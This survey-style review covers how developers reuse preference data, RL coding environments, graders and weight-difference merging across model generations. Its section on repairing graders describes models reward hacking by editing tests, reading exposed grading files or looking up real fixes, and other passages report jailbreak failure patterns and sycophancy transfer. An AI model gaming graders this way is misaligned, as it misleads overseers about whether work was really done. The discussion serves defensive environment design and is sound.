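*CroCo* (2026) tested preference pairs both on the model that generated them and on a different model. Pairs that the 3-billion-parameter Aya model generated for itself worked well, coming out ahead in 11 of 14 settings. EuroLLM-9B gained at most 1.7 points, and often nothing, from training on Aya's pairs, and did much better with its own.

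Old pairs also seem to lose more value as models get stronger. Tülu 3's newer pairs beat UltraFeedback, an older public preference dataset, by 1.8 points on the 8-billion-parameter model and by 3.3 points on the 70-billion-parameter one. *Tulu 3* suggests that the larger model may have had less to learn from UltraFeedback because it was already better than most of the models that wrote the dataset's responses. The newer dataset was also several times larger, so age is not the only possible explanation.

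Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* that the difference in quality between the two responses in a preference pair matters more than the quality of either. They kept only the UltraFeedback responses from models weaker than Llama 3.2 3B, then trained newer Llama models on them. SFT on the preferred responses lowered the 8-billion-parameter model's average score from 63.9 to 56.1, since it was imitating weaker models. DPO on the same pairs raised the score from 63.9 to 64.5.

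A toy experiment in the same study shows how this can happen. A Llama model averaged 5.9 bold headings per response. After SFT on responses with three headings, it averaged 4.4. After DPO on pairs in which a response with three headings beat one with two, it averaged 81.1. The pairs had taught the model to use more headings rather than to aim for three.

In their main test, Geng and colleagues had two small Qwen 2.5 models answer Tülu's prompts and always labelled the 3-billion-parameter model's response as better than the 1.5-billion-parameter model's. Training on these weak pairs improved two larger models slightly more than their original preference data did. Tülu 3 8B SFT rose from 57.2 to 63.4 with the weak pairs and to 63.0 with the original Tülu pairs, whose responses came from much stronger models. OLMo 2 7B rose from 50.0 to 55.0 with the weak pairs and to 54.8 with its own dataset.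 The weak pairs were made for this experiment, but a developer's old pairs would be similar in that their responses also came from models no better than the one being trained.

The approach produced smaller gains when a model much weaker than the student wrote the preferred responses. Training made the student worse when the preferred responses came from a 72-billion-parameter model and the rejected ones from a 32- or 14-billion-parameter model, perhaps because DPO was lowering the probability of responses better than any the student could write.

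Geng and colleagues also analysed a much simpler learner, logistic regression, in which the useful signal from a set of pairs is proportional to

*(α_c − α_r)(1 − α₀²)*

Each α measures how closely a model matches the truth, with 1 for a perfect match. α_c and α_r are the values for the two models that label the data, and α₀ is the value for the learner. From the same pairs, a learner with α₀ = 0.95 receives only about an eighth of the signal that a learner with α₀ = 0.5 does. If large language models behave similarly, the same pairs will help each successor less than they helped its predecessor.

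Ettinger and colleagues at Ai2 used delta learning to get further gains from old data for Olmo 3. Further SFT on reasoning traces from Qwen3 32B had started to make the Think model worse, but pairing those traces with worse responses produced preference data that improved it. Text that no longer helps as a demonstration can therefore still be useful as the preferred response in a pair.

Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues, in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (October 2026), reported a weakness in preference datasets that rely on just two models. They rebuilt the preference data for OLMo 2 1B, which had responses from many models and labels from an AI judge, so that one model wrote all the preferred responses and a smaller model from the same family wrote all the rejected ones. The original data raised OLMo 2 1B's average score by 4.8 points. The rebuilt versions, made with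 several pairs of models, lowered it by 0.14 points on average.

Their explanation is that the student learns the two writers' styles. Suppose the preferred writer uses some feature, such as bullet points, in a share p_c of its responses and the other writer uses it in a share p_r. Someone who looked only at that feature could pick the preferred response with probability ½ + ½|p_c − p_r|, which is 75% for shares of 80% and 30%. Collecting more pairs doesn't help, because the new pairs have the same bias. When many models write the responses, their stylistic differences partly cancel out.

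The two studies got conflicting results for pairs from just two models, and the reason is unclear because they used different writers and mostly different students. Both found that datasets with many writers work. Curci and colleagues also found that the original OLMo 2 1B data improved the average scores of six other models from four families. None of the six was a successor to OLMo 2, but this is still fairly direct evidence that a preference dataset can remain useful after the model it was made for is replaced. Reusing old pairs is probably safer when they come from several generations of models than when they all come from a single model and its smaller sibling.

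### Keeping the prompts and replacing the responses

Much of an old preference dataset doesn't depend on where the responses came from. A developer can reuse the prompts, the guidelines for annotators and the rubrics for AI judges. Human judgements of fixed texts also remain useful. If one explanation was clearer than another in 2024, it still is, and the developer can train a new reward model on that comparison. The developer mainly needs new responses, with new labels.

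The Tülu team refreshed three public preference datasets, including UltraFeedback, by keeping the prompts, having a newer set of models write responses, and using GPT-4o to label them. Training on the refreshed datasets produced better models than training on the originals.

Prompts can also become outdated when they come from the middle of a conversation, because they include the old model's earlier replies. Nie and colleagues compared RL training of the same chatbot on prompts from conversations with the latest model and on prompts from conversations with earlier versions. In a live test, training on the recent prompts led to 10.6% more engagement among active users.

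AI judges have made new labels very cheap. For Tülu 3, GPT-4o rated each response from 1 to 5 for helpfulness, instruction-following, honesty and truthfulness. Geng and colleagues put the cost at about $10,000, or less than four cents for each of some 271,000 pairs. The choice of judge made little difference. When the Tülu team tried five judges on the same 10,000 prompts, the trained models' average scores ranged only from 56.6 to 57.3. Even a rule that always prefers the bigger model's response agreed with GPT-4o on 80.5% of pairs.

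A developer does not have to relabel everything. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) describes a compromise in which the new model writes one batch of responses before training, and the developer labels them and mixes them with the existing pairs, which avoids calling a judge throughout training. *Spread Preference Annotation* (2024) has the model label its own new pairs with the DPO score defined above, preferring the response whose probability has risen more since preference training began. This extends the old judgements to new responses with little extra work, but also carries over any errors in them.

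Developers can also reuse what they have learned about which comparisons to trust. In *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources*, Driss, Frick and colleagues (2026) give every comparison a weight. They calculate how a small change in each weight would affect the finished reward model's loss on a small, trusted set of examples, and adjust the weights accordingly. Because this takes a lot of compute, they calculated the weights with a 0.5-billion-parameter reward model, then applied them to models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. The weights improved all three models' performance on science, mathematics and coding preferences. A formula that predicts a comparison's weight from its text also worked on comparisons the small model had never seen.

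Adding 110,000 AI labels to 45,000 human labels gave the best results when the weights were used, but without them it was no better than using the human labels alone. Driss and colleagues tested transfer to larger reward models rather than to a new generation of models, and they did not use those reward models to train chat models.

### Whether safety behaviour carries over

Preference data can improve a model's general abilities while making it less safe. In the experiments by Geng and colleagues, Tülu 3 8B SFT averaged 93.2 on six safety tests before preference training, 87.3 after training on the original Tülu pairs, and 85.5 after training on the pairs from the small Qwen models. The model still refused openly unsafe requests about as often, but its average on tests with adversarial prompts, which try to get a model to comply with requests it should refuse, fell from 90.1 to 79.1 with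 the Tülu pairs and to 74.7 with the Qwen pairs.

The researchers suspect that the labels in the Qwen pairs favored less safe responses, because the larger Qwen model, whose responses were always labeled better, was easier to manipulate than the smaller one. Training on preference pairs can pass on any difference between the models that wrote the responses, including differences the developer didn't intend to teach. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports a similar effect, where training on pairs about neutral subjects made models more likely to agree with users.

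Even good safety data may not produce the same behaviour on a new base model. Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, using base models with 1 billion parameters. They pretrained three models on each of 25 data mixtures, changing only the random seed, which sets the initial weights and the order of the data. They then applied the same published post-training to every base model, with SFT on the Tülu 3 data, which includes safety examples, followed by DPO on the OLMo 2 1B preference pairs. They did this twice per base model, changing only the order of the examples, which gave 150 models. They sampled 20 responses from each model to each of 3,212 adversarial prompts and recorded how often each model failed to refuse.

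Two models with the same base failed on nearly the same prompts, with an average correlation of 0.984 between their failure rates. The correlation fell to 0.811 when the pretraining seed differed, and to 0.779 when the pretraining data differed as well. The type of attack that worked best on one model also worked best on the other in 67% of pairs with the same base, but in only 27% of pairs from different runs on the same data.

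The prompts that most often defeated one model still worked about 93% as often on a model from another run. The shared training seems to have reproduced the broad pattern of refusals but not its exact gaps. The pretraining run accounted for about a third of the variation in the overall failure rate.

Chang and colleagues found an almost identical difference between same-base and different-base models after replacing the safety examples with others, so a quirk of one safety dataset does not explain the result. Their automatic judge missed many refusals, but human labels for four of the models showed the same pattern. Larger models might behave more consistently. Most of the safety examples were in the SFT data, so the study tests the whole recipe rather than the preference pairs alone.

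A real successor differs from its predecessor by much more than a random seed. If the pattern holds for larger models, a developer can reuse its safety data but has to search for the new model's weaknesses from scratch. Preference pairs collected to fix the old model's failures may address attacks that don't work on the new model and miss some that do.

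## Reinforcement learning environments and graders

An RL environment contains no responses from the old model, so a developer can train a new model in it without passing on the old model's style or mistakes. Predicting how much the new model will learn is harder, because in RL a model learns only from tasks it sometimes passes and sometimes fails, and those tasks differ between models.

### A repository with failing tests

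Many coding environments start from a bug that someone has already fixed. The builder takes a code repository, rewinds it to just before the fix, and packs it into a container, an isolated copy of an operating system with the necessary software installed. The model gets a prompt describing the bug, then reads files, edits them and runs commands until it stops. A grader then runs tests that fail on the unfixed code, and gives a reward of 1 if they all pass and 0 otherwise.

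*Scaling Agentic RL*, from Prime Intellect, a company that runs a public hub for RL environments, shows what a builder has to write for a coding task. The stored data are the starting code, the tests, and the original programmer's fix, which serves as a reference. One function prepares the repository, another records the model's changes, and a third adds the tests and runs them. Two checks show whether the task works: the tests must pass with the reference fix applied and fail on the unchanged code.

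Kourabi and Patel describe SWE-rebench, an automated pipeline that began with 450,000 proposed code changes on GitHub and produced only 21,336 usable tasks.

None of this work depends on the model. The scaffold sends the model text and turns its replies into commands, so any model that can exchange text in the expected format can attempt the task. OpenEnv's *Environments*, a catalogue of open environments, includes one that runs a coding agent on any model behind an OpenAI-compatible endpoint, which accepts requests in a widely used format. Prime Intellect goes further by separating the tasks, the harness and the machines that run them into layers, so a developer can replace one without rewriting the others.

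### What a group of attempts can teach

Olmo 3's RL builds on group relative policy optimization (GRPO), an algorithm that compares several attempts at the same task. The model makes G attempts, the grader gives each a reward r, and each attempt gets an advantage:

*Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r₁ … r_G)) / std(r₁ … r_G)*

Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If every attempt in a group passes, or every attempt fails, each reward equals the group's mean, so all the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from that group.

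Suppose the model passes each attempt independently with probability p, its pass rate. All G attempts pass with probability pᴳ and all fail with probability (1 − p)ᴳ, so

*P(group contains both outcomes) = 1 − pᴳ − (1 − p)ᴳ*

A developer could also keep sampling until both outcomes appear. *Single-stream Policy Optimization* (2025) derives the average number of attempts this takes, which is 1/(p(1 − p)) − 1.

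| Pass rate | Chance that 16 attempts contain both outcomes | Average attempts until both appear |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 15% | 100 |
| 5% | 56% | 20 |
| 50% | over 99.9% | 3 |
| 70% | 99.7% | 4 |
| 98% | 28% | 50 |
| 99.9% | 2% | 1,000 |

The size of the advantages also matters. If one attempt in 16 passes, the formula gives it an advantage of 3.9 and each of the others −0.26. Ettinger and colleagues left out the division by the standard deviation for Olmo 3 because dividing gives extra weight to tasks that the model nearly always passes or fails. Without the division, the average size of the advantages is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the pass rate. This product is 0.25 at a pass rate of 50%, 0.21 at 70% and 0.02 at 98%.

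These figures assume that the grader only passes or fails an attempt. Partial credit, such as the share of tests passed, can distinguish between failed attempts and so provide a signal on tasks the model never completes. The Olmo team tried both kinds of reward for code.

### The same tasks on a stronger model

A predecessor might pass one task 60% of the time and another 0.1% of the time. With 16 attempts per task, the first nearly always produces a mixed group, with both passes and failures, while the second does so 2% of the time. A stronger successor might pass the first task 98% of the time and the second 5% of the time. The first would then produce a mixed group in only 28% of cases and the second in 56%, making the second task more useful than the first even though neither has changed.

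Prime Intellect's *General Agent* (2026) used GLM-5.1, a strong open model, to generate small simulated businesses, each with a database, tools for changing it, and five tiers of increasingly difficult tasks. A weaker model, GPT-5-mini, attempted each task 20 times, and the company kept the task only if the pass rate fell in the range intended for its tier. This produced 4,504 tasks, which GLM-5.1 then attempted too.

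| Tier | GPT-5-mini pass rate (%) | GLM-5.1 pass rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (easiest) | 92.8 | 96.1 |
| 1 | 75.7 | 92.8 |
| 2 | 60.1 | 89.5 |
| 3 | 40.7 | 86.3 |
| 4 (hardest) | 25.1 | 79.2 |

GLM-5.1's median pass rate in the hardest tier was 98%, so on half of those tasks, a group of 16 attempts would include both passes and failures at most 28% of the time. At a pass rate of 25%, which was GPT-5-mini's average, a group would include both 99% of the time. Prime Intellect concludes that GLM-5.1 has little left to learn from these tasks. They were still useful for a weaker Qwen model with 30 billion parameters, whose average reward on them rose from 30% to about 70% in 200 steps of RL.

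A stronger model doesn't do better on every task, though. On the fourth tier of a family of tasks where the agent books spa treatments, GPT-5-mini passed 35% of the time and GLM-5.1 passed 10%. On the fifth tier, a pregnant customer asks for a massage with soft pressure. In most of its failures there, GLM-5.1 booked the "Prenatal Massage", which sounds right but is listed in the database as medium pressure. A developer has to run the old tasks on a successor to learn which will be easy for it, because its general ability doesn't predict this reliably.

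### Choosing tasks by pass rate

For Epoch AI's newsletter, Barber and Denain gathered the views of 18 people at environment start-ups and AI developers in 2026. Several wanted a task's pass rate to be at least 2% to 3%, or at least one success in 64 or 128 attempts. The formula shows why such a low rate can be enough when groups are large. At a 2% pass rate, a group of 16 attempts contains at least one success 28% of the time, and a group of 64 does 73% of the time. One interviewee also wanted a range of difficulty that included tasks with a pass rate of zero, since these can become learnable during training. Once a task's pass rate reaches about 70%, a developer might replace it with a harder one.

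Published training methods use similar limits. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) says that many developers keep only problems that the starting model solves 20% to 80% of the time. In *S²R* (2025), a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model gave the most stable results on problems it solved 10% to 70% of the time. For the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Think, Ettinger and colleagues sampled eight attempts at each task and removed tasks with six or more successes (a pass rate above 62.5%).

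Developers who retire a task at a 70% pass rate probably do so because harder tasks offer more room for improvement. RL can add at most 30 points to the task's pass rate, and some of the remaining failures may be grading errors. The arithmetic of GRPO doesn't explain the choice, since the signal at 70% is still 84% as strong as at its peak.

Measuring pass rates with only a few attempts saves compute but is unreliable. Under the Olmo rule, a task that the model solves half the time has a one-in-seven chance of removal. A model with a 5% pass rate on a task fails all eight attempts two-thirds of the time. *What Outcome RL Buys* (2026) compared 19 pairs of base models and their RL-trained versions and found 448 cases in which only the RL-trained version had solved a problem. Given more attempts, the base models solved 244 of them, or 54%. A developer who deletes every task with no successes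 in eight attempts will therefore lose some that the model could have learned through RL.

A true zero is ambiguous too, since the task may be impossible. One of Barber and Denain's interviewees would accept such a task only if a second person had solved it without seeing the answer. A stronger model's success is also evidence that a task can be solved. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025) ran a weak and a strong model 16 times on each problem and, for science, kept only the problems on which the strong model's pass rate was at least 50 percentage points higher. The strong model's successes suggest that the problem and its answer are sound, and the weak model fails often enough that it can still learn from the problem. A developer that has just trained a successor already has a weaker and a stronger model, and can use them to filter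 tasks meant for smaller models.

Tasks filtered for one model may be good enough for a closely related model. The Olmo team lacked the time and compute to filter tasks again for its 32-billion-parameter model, so it started from the set it had filtered for the smaller one. In a separate experiment on the 7-billion-parameter model, the SFT version learned about equally well whether tasks were filtered with its own pass rates or with those of the better, preference-trained version. The gap between GPT-5-mini and GLM-5.1 suggests that reusing filtered tasks wouldn't work across a large jump in ability.

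Another option is to filter during training. *DAPO* (2025), from ByteDance and Tsinghua, reports that the share of problems with all attempts correct kept rising as the model improved. Its method therefore discards groups in which all 16 attempts passed or all 16 failed, and samples more problems until the batch is full. A 32-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 42% on the 2024 AIME without this step and 50% with it. Olmo 3 used a more efficient version, and *Online Difficulty Filtering for Reasoning Oriented Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a stricter one that can also drop groups with pass rates below 20% or above 80%.

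Filtering during training lets a developer reuse an old task set without sorting it first, but generating the discarded attempts still takes compute. *Single-stream Policy Optimization* notes that published comparisons often count only the steps in which the model learned, though there may be five times as many sampling steps. The benefit is also uncertain. In *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025), a model's accuracy peaked at around step 75, after which the run with filtering improved less than the run without it.

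### Harder versions and longer tasks

When a task becomes too easy for a successor model, the developer can often build a harder one from the same parts. Prime Intellect's task-writing agent had nine ways to do this, including adding more records to search, imposing a budget, forbidding two bookings with the same therapist, supplying tools that look relevant but aren't, and adding spelling mistakes to the request. In the spa-booking task, the database grew from 10 records to 184 over five tiers, and the reference solution grew from three steps to eight. Prime Intellect ran more than 1,000 of these agents in parallel for several days with very little supervision. It plans to continue from the hardest tier, using a stronger model to set the difficulty.

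OpenEnv lists a suite of 400 environments that generate reasoning problems at whatever difficulty the developer chooses. Developers can also make new tasks from a code repository. Kourabi and Patel describe SWE-smith, which uses a language model to plant bugs in working code, keeps the bugs that break at least one test, and combines several into a harder task that spans multiple files.

A harder version of a task doesn't always teach a new skill. A model that can book three spa treatments within a budget may learn little from booking five. Barber and Denain's interviewees expected more of the growth to come from longer tasks, in which an agent works across several applications. In coding, they described a move from isolated bugs towards environments with the tools a working programmer would have, such as a code host, an issue tracker and an editor. Builders can assemble some of these from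 old environments. Kourabi and Patel give the example of connecting a Slack replica to a code editor, so that someone can message the agent mid-task to ask for a different feature.

### Repairing graders

A grader can reward an attempt that didn't solve the task or reject one that did, and a new model can make either error more serious. The first error is called reward hacking when the model has found a way to exploit it. Barber and Denain's interviewees named resistance to reward hacking as the most important quality of an environment. In one example, a repository still contained its later commits, so a model could look up the real fix.

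GRPO can quickly make such an exploit common. Suppose a successor can't solve a task legitimately but finds the loophole in 5% of attempts. More than half of its groups of 16 attempts will contain at least one success, and every success will be a hack that gets a large positive advantage over the failed attempts. If the predecessor found the loophole only once in 1,000 attempts, only about 2% of its groups would have contained a hack. A long record of safe use with older models is therefore weak evidence that a grader will be safe with a new one.

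Prime Intellect saw models learn to hack graders in its own training runs. The model works in the same container as the grading software, so it may be able to edit a test or find the expected answer. Two public task sets, R2E-Gym and Multi-SWE, left grading files where a model could read them. This was reasonable with the task sets' original software, which added the model only at evaluation time, but it is unsafe for RL. Prime Intellect now hides those files until the attempt is over. It considers this a partial fix and plans to move grading to a separate container that the model can't access.

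A developer can also add measurements that don't affect the reward. One OpenEnv environment rewards a model for defending an assigned answer, and the score peaks when the argument contains eight marked claims. It also runs four checks that don't count toward the score, to show whether the model is gaming the format. Because passing these checks earns no reward, they are more likely to stay informative as training proceeds.

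Graders can also fail correct work. Tests taken from a real code change may require the exact wording of an error message, or the name of an internal function that isn't in the prompt. Running the reference fix doesn't reveal this problem, because that fix passes its own tests. A successor model that finds a different, equally good solution gets a zero, and RL then trains the model away from that solution. Prime Intellect is working on using AI agents to judge such cases.

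Simpler faults are also common. Prime Intellect tested several public task sets with and without the reference fix, and reran failures to find tests that gave inconsistent results. In R2E-Gym, 4,522 of 4,578 tasks passed these checks. In Multi-SWE, only 2,232 of 4,703 did, partly because some tasks counted as solved without any edits. Prime Intellect's filtered version of SWE-rebench-V2 kept 6,275 of 32,079 tasks. A developer who measured a new model's pass rate on the unfiltered sets would have mistaken many broken tasks for hard ones and some for easy ones.

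Most of these repairs are permanent. Once someone removes a repository's later history or fixes a test, every later model trains on the corrected version. But the search for new exploits has to start again with each stronger model, and the interviewees said it takes many rounds.

### Old attempts as training data

An environment that is too easy for RL can still supply demonstrations for a successor's mid-training. Imitation needs only one good attempt at a task, whereas GRPO needs both good and bad attempts to compare. Barber and Denain report that companies trailing the leaders tend to rely more on this kind of imitation because large-scale RL is hard to run. Kourabi and Patel cite a Meta coding model whose mid-training data included attempts that an earlier version had made during its own RL. Meta found that the benefits of mid-training remained after later stages such as SFT.

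Prime Intellect tested how much such records can improve a model that has had no post-training. It fine-tuned a 30-billion-parameter Nemotron base model on 4,417 of GLM-5.1's attempts at the General Agent tasks, including the failed ones. The model's score on BFCL, a test of calling software functions, rose from 18.9% to 52.3%. On a subset of MCP-Atlas, which requires longer sequences of tool use, it rose from 0.6% to 12.1%. Nvidia's own post-trained version, which learned from vastly more data, scored 73.5% and 45.5%. Fine-tuning on the attempts therefore achieved about 61% of Nvidia's gain on BFCL and 26% on MCP-Atlas. The attempts came from a strong current model rather than from a predecessor of Nemotron, so a developer's older records might help less.

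Using old attempts in mid-training also changes how useful the environment is for RL, because a model that has seen successful solutions will start with higher pass rates on the same tasks. A task's pass rate may rise from 0.1% to 5%, which makes it useful for RL, or from 70% to 98%, which leaves little to learn. The developer therefore needs to measure pass rates on the model that will start RL rather than on the raw base model, as the Olmo team did for its smaller model.

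Old records can also contain grading errors. If a predecessor passed some tasks by looking up the fix, training on those "successful" attempts will teach the successor to do the same. Before using the records in mid-training, a developer can search them for the exploit and run the repaired grader on any resulting code it has kept.

### Prices and sharing

Barber and Denain's interviewees said a task usually costs $200 to $2,000, though complex software tasks can cost $20,000 in rare cases. A simple website replica costs about $20,000, and one interviewee mentioned around $300,000 for a faithful copy of a product like Slack. A replica can support hundreds of tasks, so the price per task is much lower.

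Running a task may cost more than buying it. Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025), in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, estimated that each task would soon use $2,400 of compute over its lifetime. They assumed that each attempt would use 500,000 tokens at $15 per million, or $7.50. With 64 attempts per task, one training run costs $480 per task, and they assumed that developers would use each task five times across research and production. They concluded that economising on the tasks makes little sense.

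All three work for Mechanize, which sells RL environments and would benefit if developers agreed. The estimate was also a forecast. At the 100,000 tokens per attempt they were seeing in August 2025, the same calculation gives $480 over five runs. The $15 was the price customers paid for Grok 4's output, which fairly measures the developer's cost only if the developer could have sold the same computing time to someone else.

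For smaller models, the compute can be almost negligible. Prime Intellect's *Own Your Intelligence* reports that the company built 2,500 office-work tasks with Nvidia and trained a Nemotron model on them in about 11 hours on 128 GB200 chips. That is a little over half a chip-hour per task, or less than $6 even at $10 per chip-hour, so a developer training a model of this kind has far more to gain from reusing tasks than from saving compute.

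For a frontier model, the larger saving may come from dropping tasks the model no longer learns from. Under Mechanize's assumptions, testing a task with eight attempts costs $60, while a full run on a task the model always passes wastes $480.

Prices at the top of the market have since risen. In July 2026, 许's *SemiAnalysis最新对谈* reported SemiAnalysis's view that developers would pay more than $10,000 for a single first-rate coding task that takes an engineer a full day to design. SemiAnalysis also expected the leading developers to budget well over $10 billion for RL environment data that year. That is still small compared with their spending on hardware. Anthropic alone spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Josh You's *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. Prices have probably risen partly because the cheaper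 tasks become too easy with each generation of models. If so, a developer can keep its old environments for free but will pay more for each new task its next model needs.

Investors seem to expect demand for environments to last. Dina (2026) reports in *Bespoke Labs raises $40M to train reliable AI agents* that insiders from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta are among those funding Bespoke Labs, which builds environments. Kourabi and Patel counted more than 35 such companies at the start of the year.

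Several developers can share the cost of an environment if none of them insists on exclusive rights. Two founders told Barber and Denain that exclusive rights cost four to five times as much, a premium roughly equal to what a seller would lose by turning away three or four other customers. EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* relays reports from November 2026 that American companies also supply Chinese developers with some RL environments, along with other training data.

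Sharing also requires a common format. Public task sets used to come with their own harnesses, containers and grading scripts, which developers had to adapt one by one. Prime Intellect has put about 365,000 tasks from 23 sets behind a single interface while keeping each set's own scoring method. OpenEnv similarly standardizes three operations: starting a task, taking an action and reporting the current state. According to Kourabi and Patel, Anthropic requires its suppliers to build on specified container frameworks in most domains.

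Developers hardly need a shared format to reuse mathematics problems. The DAPO team collected 17,000 problems and rewrote those with awkward answers so that a simple program could check the result. For example, if the answer had the form (a + √b)/c, the team changed the required answer to a + b + c. The team made the set to train a Qwen model, and Ai2 later used 2,584 of the problems to train Olmo 3 Think, which is built on a different developer's base model.

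## Adding the old model's weight changes to a new base model

Demonstrations, preference pairs and environments only improve a new model if the developer trains on them again. Adding the old model's weight changes to the new base could avoid that training altogether. The developer subtracts the old base model's weights from those of the old post-trained model, then adds the difference to the new base:

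*θ_merged = θ′_base + (θ_post − θ_base)*

If a weight was 0.50 in the old base, 0.53 after post-training and 0.61 in the new base, it becomes 0.64 in the merged model. Repeating this sum for billions of weights takes no data and very little compute. Outsiders can do it too, because many developers publish base and post-trained weights without the data behind them.

Adding the old model's weight changes to a new base model only makes sense if every weight in one model has a counterpart in the other. *Param∆ for Direct Weight Mixing* (Cao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) therefore requires both models to have the same number of layers, attention heads and dimensions, and the same tokenizer. These properties are quick to check, but it is harder to tell whether a given weight has the same function in both models.

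### Why the two bases must be close relatives

The neurons in a layer have no natural order. One training run might produce a network whose 12th neuron responds to negation and whose 40th responds to dates, while another run produces the reverse. Both networks work equally well, but a change meant for the first network's negation neuron would alter the second network's date neuron.

*Update Your Transformer to the Latest Release* (Rinaldi, Capitani and colleagues, 2025) shows how to reorder a network's neurons without changing its output. Suppose W₁ and W₂ are the weight matrices of two successive layers, and P is a matrix that reorders neurons. Replacing W₁ with PW₁ shuffles the neurons, and replacing W₂ with W₂Pᵀ undoes the shuffle. Wang (2026), in *Block-Level Weight-Space Structure Persists Under Post-Training*, did this to one block of a small Qwen2.5 model. The block's output changed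 only by rounding error, but the cosine similarity between its weights and those of the instruct version fell from about 1 (identical directions) to 0.002, where 0 means unrelated directions.

A common test of whether two models share an arrangement is to walk in a straight line from one to the other:

*θ(λ) = (1 − λ)θ_A + λθ_B, with λ going from 0 to 1*

Each point on the line is a model whose weights are a blend of the two. If the blends predict text about as well as the two originals, the models have linear mode connectivity. If the loss rises along the line, the height of the rise is called the barrier. *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers* (Li and Shen, 2026) explains that models from independent training runs often have large barriers between them even when they behave alike. A low barrier suggests, but doesn't guarantee, that an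 old weight difference will work on a new base.

Ordinary post-training usually keeps a model connected to its base. Wang found no barrier between the base and instruct versions of Qwen2.5 1.5B and 7B, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, but did find one for Llama 3.2 1B. Heavy further pretraining can break this connection. Qwen2.5-Coder and Qwen2.5-Math both began as the general Qwen2.5 base and then trained on a lot of specialised text. Between the 1.5-billion-parameter versions and their base, the loss rose by 6.7 to 7.8 nats. A rise of 7 nats means that the typical probability of the correct next token falls by a factor of about 1,100. A shared ancestor therefore doesn't keep two models connected if the successor has moved too far from it.

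### From Llama 3.0 to Llama 3.1

Lin, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Model Development through Fine-tuning Transfer*, tried the method on two generations of Meta's 8-billion-parameter Llama model. They subtracted the weights of the Llama 3.0 base from those of Llama 3.0 Instruct and added the difference to the Llama 3.1 base. The score of Meta's own Llama 3.1 Instruct is the fresh score used to calculate the share of the gain recovered.

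| Test | Llama 3.1 base | With the 3.0 difference | Llama 3.1 Instruct | Share of the gain recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval (following instructions) | 36.4 | 83.3 | 80.5 | 106% |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 21.9 | 32.6 | 31.3 | 114% |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 79.2 | 82.9 | 83.8 | 80% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 56.6 | 79.8 | 86.5 | 78% |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 19.3 | 29.9 | 50.3 | 34% |
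| MMLU (general knowledge) | 66.8 | 65.1 | 72.9 | −28% |

A model with no post-training of its own followed instructions slightly better than the official version. But it recovered only a third of the gain on MATH, and it got worse on MMLU.

The low shares mostly reflect Meta's improvements to its post-training between the two releases. The original post-training added 11.5 points on MATH to the Llama 3.0 base, and the same weight changes added 10.6 to the 3.1 base. On GSM8K, the gains were 25.5 and 23.2. The old post-training also lowered MMLU scores by similar amounts, 1.8 points on Llama 3.0 and 1.7 on Llama 3.1. The reverse experiment supports the same explanation. When Lin and colleagues added the newer 3.1 weight changes to the 3.0 base, its MATH score rose from 17.3 to 44.7, compared with 28.8 for Llama 3.0 Instruct. A developer who uses the method gets the old post-training back almost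 intact, including its weaknesses, without the benefit of anything it has since learned about post-training.

The Llama 3.1 base model probably shares much of its pretraining with Llama 3.0, because weight changes would be very unlikely to transfer so cleanly between two unrelated pretraining runs.

Cao and colleagues at Meta got similar results with the same two generations and also tested the 70-billion-parameter models. They report that the merged 70B model reached about 95% of Llama 3.1 Instruct's average performance, but that ratio of final scores includes what the new base could already do. On the 11 tests for which they also give the new base's score, the averages are 42.4 for the base, 75.7 for the merged model and 80.3 for the official one, so merging recovered 88% of the gain. Even this figure somewhat overstates how well the method works. The 70B base scored 1.3% on GSM8K, where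 the 8B base scored 50%, which suggests that the larger model was failing to answer in the expected form rather than failing at arithmetic. The form of an answer is easier to restore than a skill. On MATH, merging recovered 67% of the 70B model's gain.

They also predicted the merged models' scores by assuming that the old post-training would add as many points to the new base as it had added to the old one. Across more than 500 measurements at each size, the actual scores were about 98% of the predicted ones. The method also doesn't need precise tuning. Multiplying the difference by anything from 0.5 to 1.5 before adding it changed the scores only gradually, and most scores peaked at a multiplier near 1.

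Neither team's benchmarks include a safety test, so a developer would still have to check the merged model for harmful requests it fails to refuse, just as after retraining.

### Updating a model's knowledge

The method suits developers who want to teach an existing model new facts. Further pretraining on plain text tends to weaken a post-trained model's ability to follow instructions, so developers can train the base model instead and add the old weight difference afterwards. *Balancing Continuous Pre-Training and Instruction Fine-Tuning* (2024) compared the two approaches with Llama 3 8B. The models with the added weight difference scored 4 points higher on average after 500 million tokens of new text, and 5 points higher after a billion.

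Cao and colleagues continued pretraining the Llama 3.1 base models on a document from a field the models had not seen, then added the weight changes from Llama 3.1's post-training. The merged models answered 76.7% of 60 questions about the document correctly, while the official instruct models answered none correctly. The merged 8B model kept most of its other abilities but got worse at coding and using tools. It scored 60.4 on the programming test HumanEval, compared with 69.5 for the official model.

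*Enemray* (2026) applies the same idea to Hassaniya, the Arabic dialect of Mauritania, by adding the weight changes from further pretraining to an instruct model. Adding the post-training changes to the further-pretrained model would give the same result, because both methods add the same two changes to the old base. The project then fine-tunes the merged model on Hassaniya conversations, so the addition replaces general post-training but not specialised post-training.

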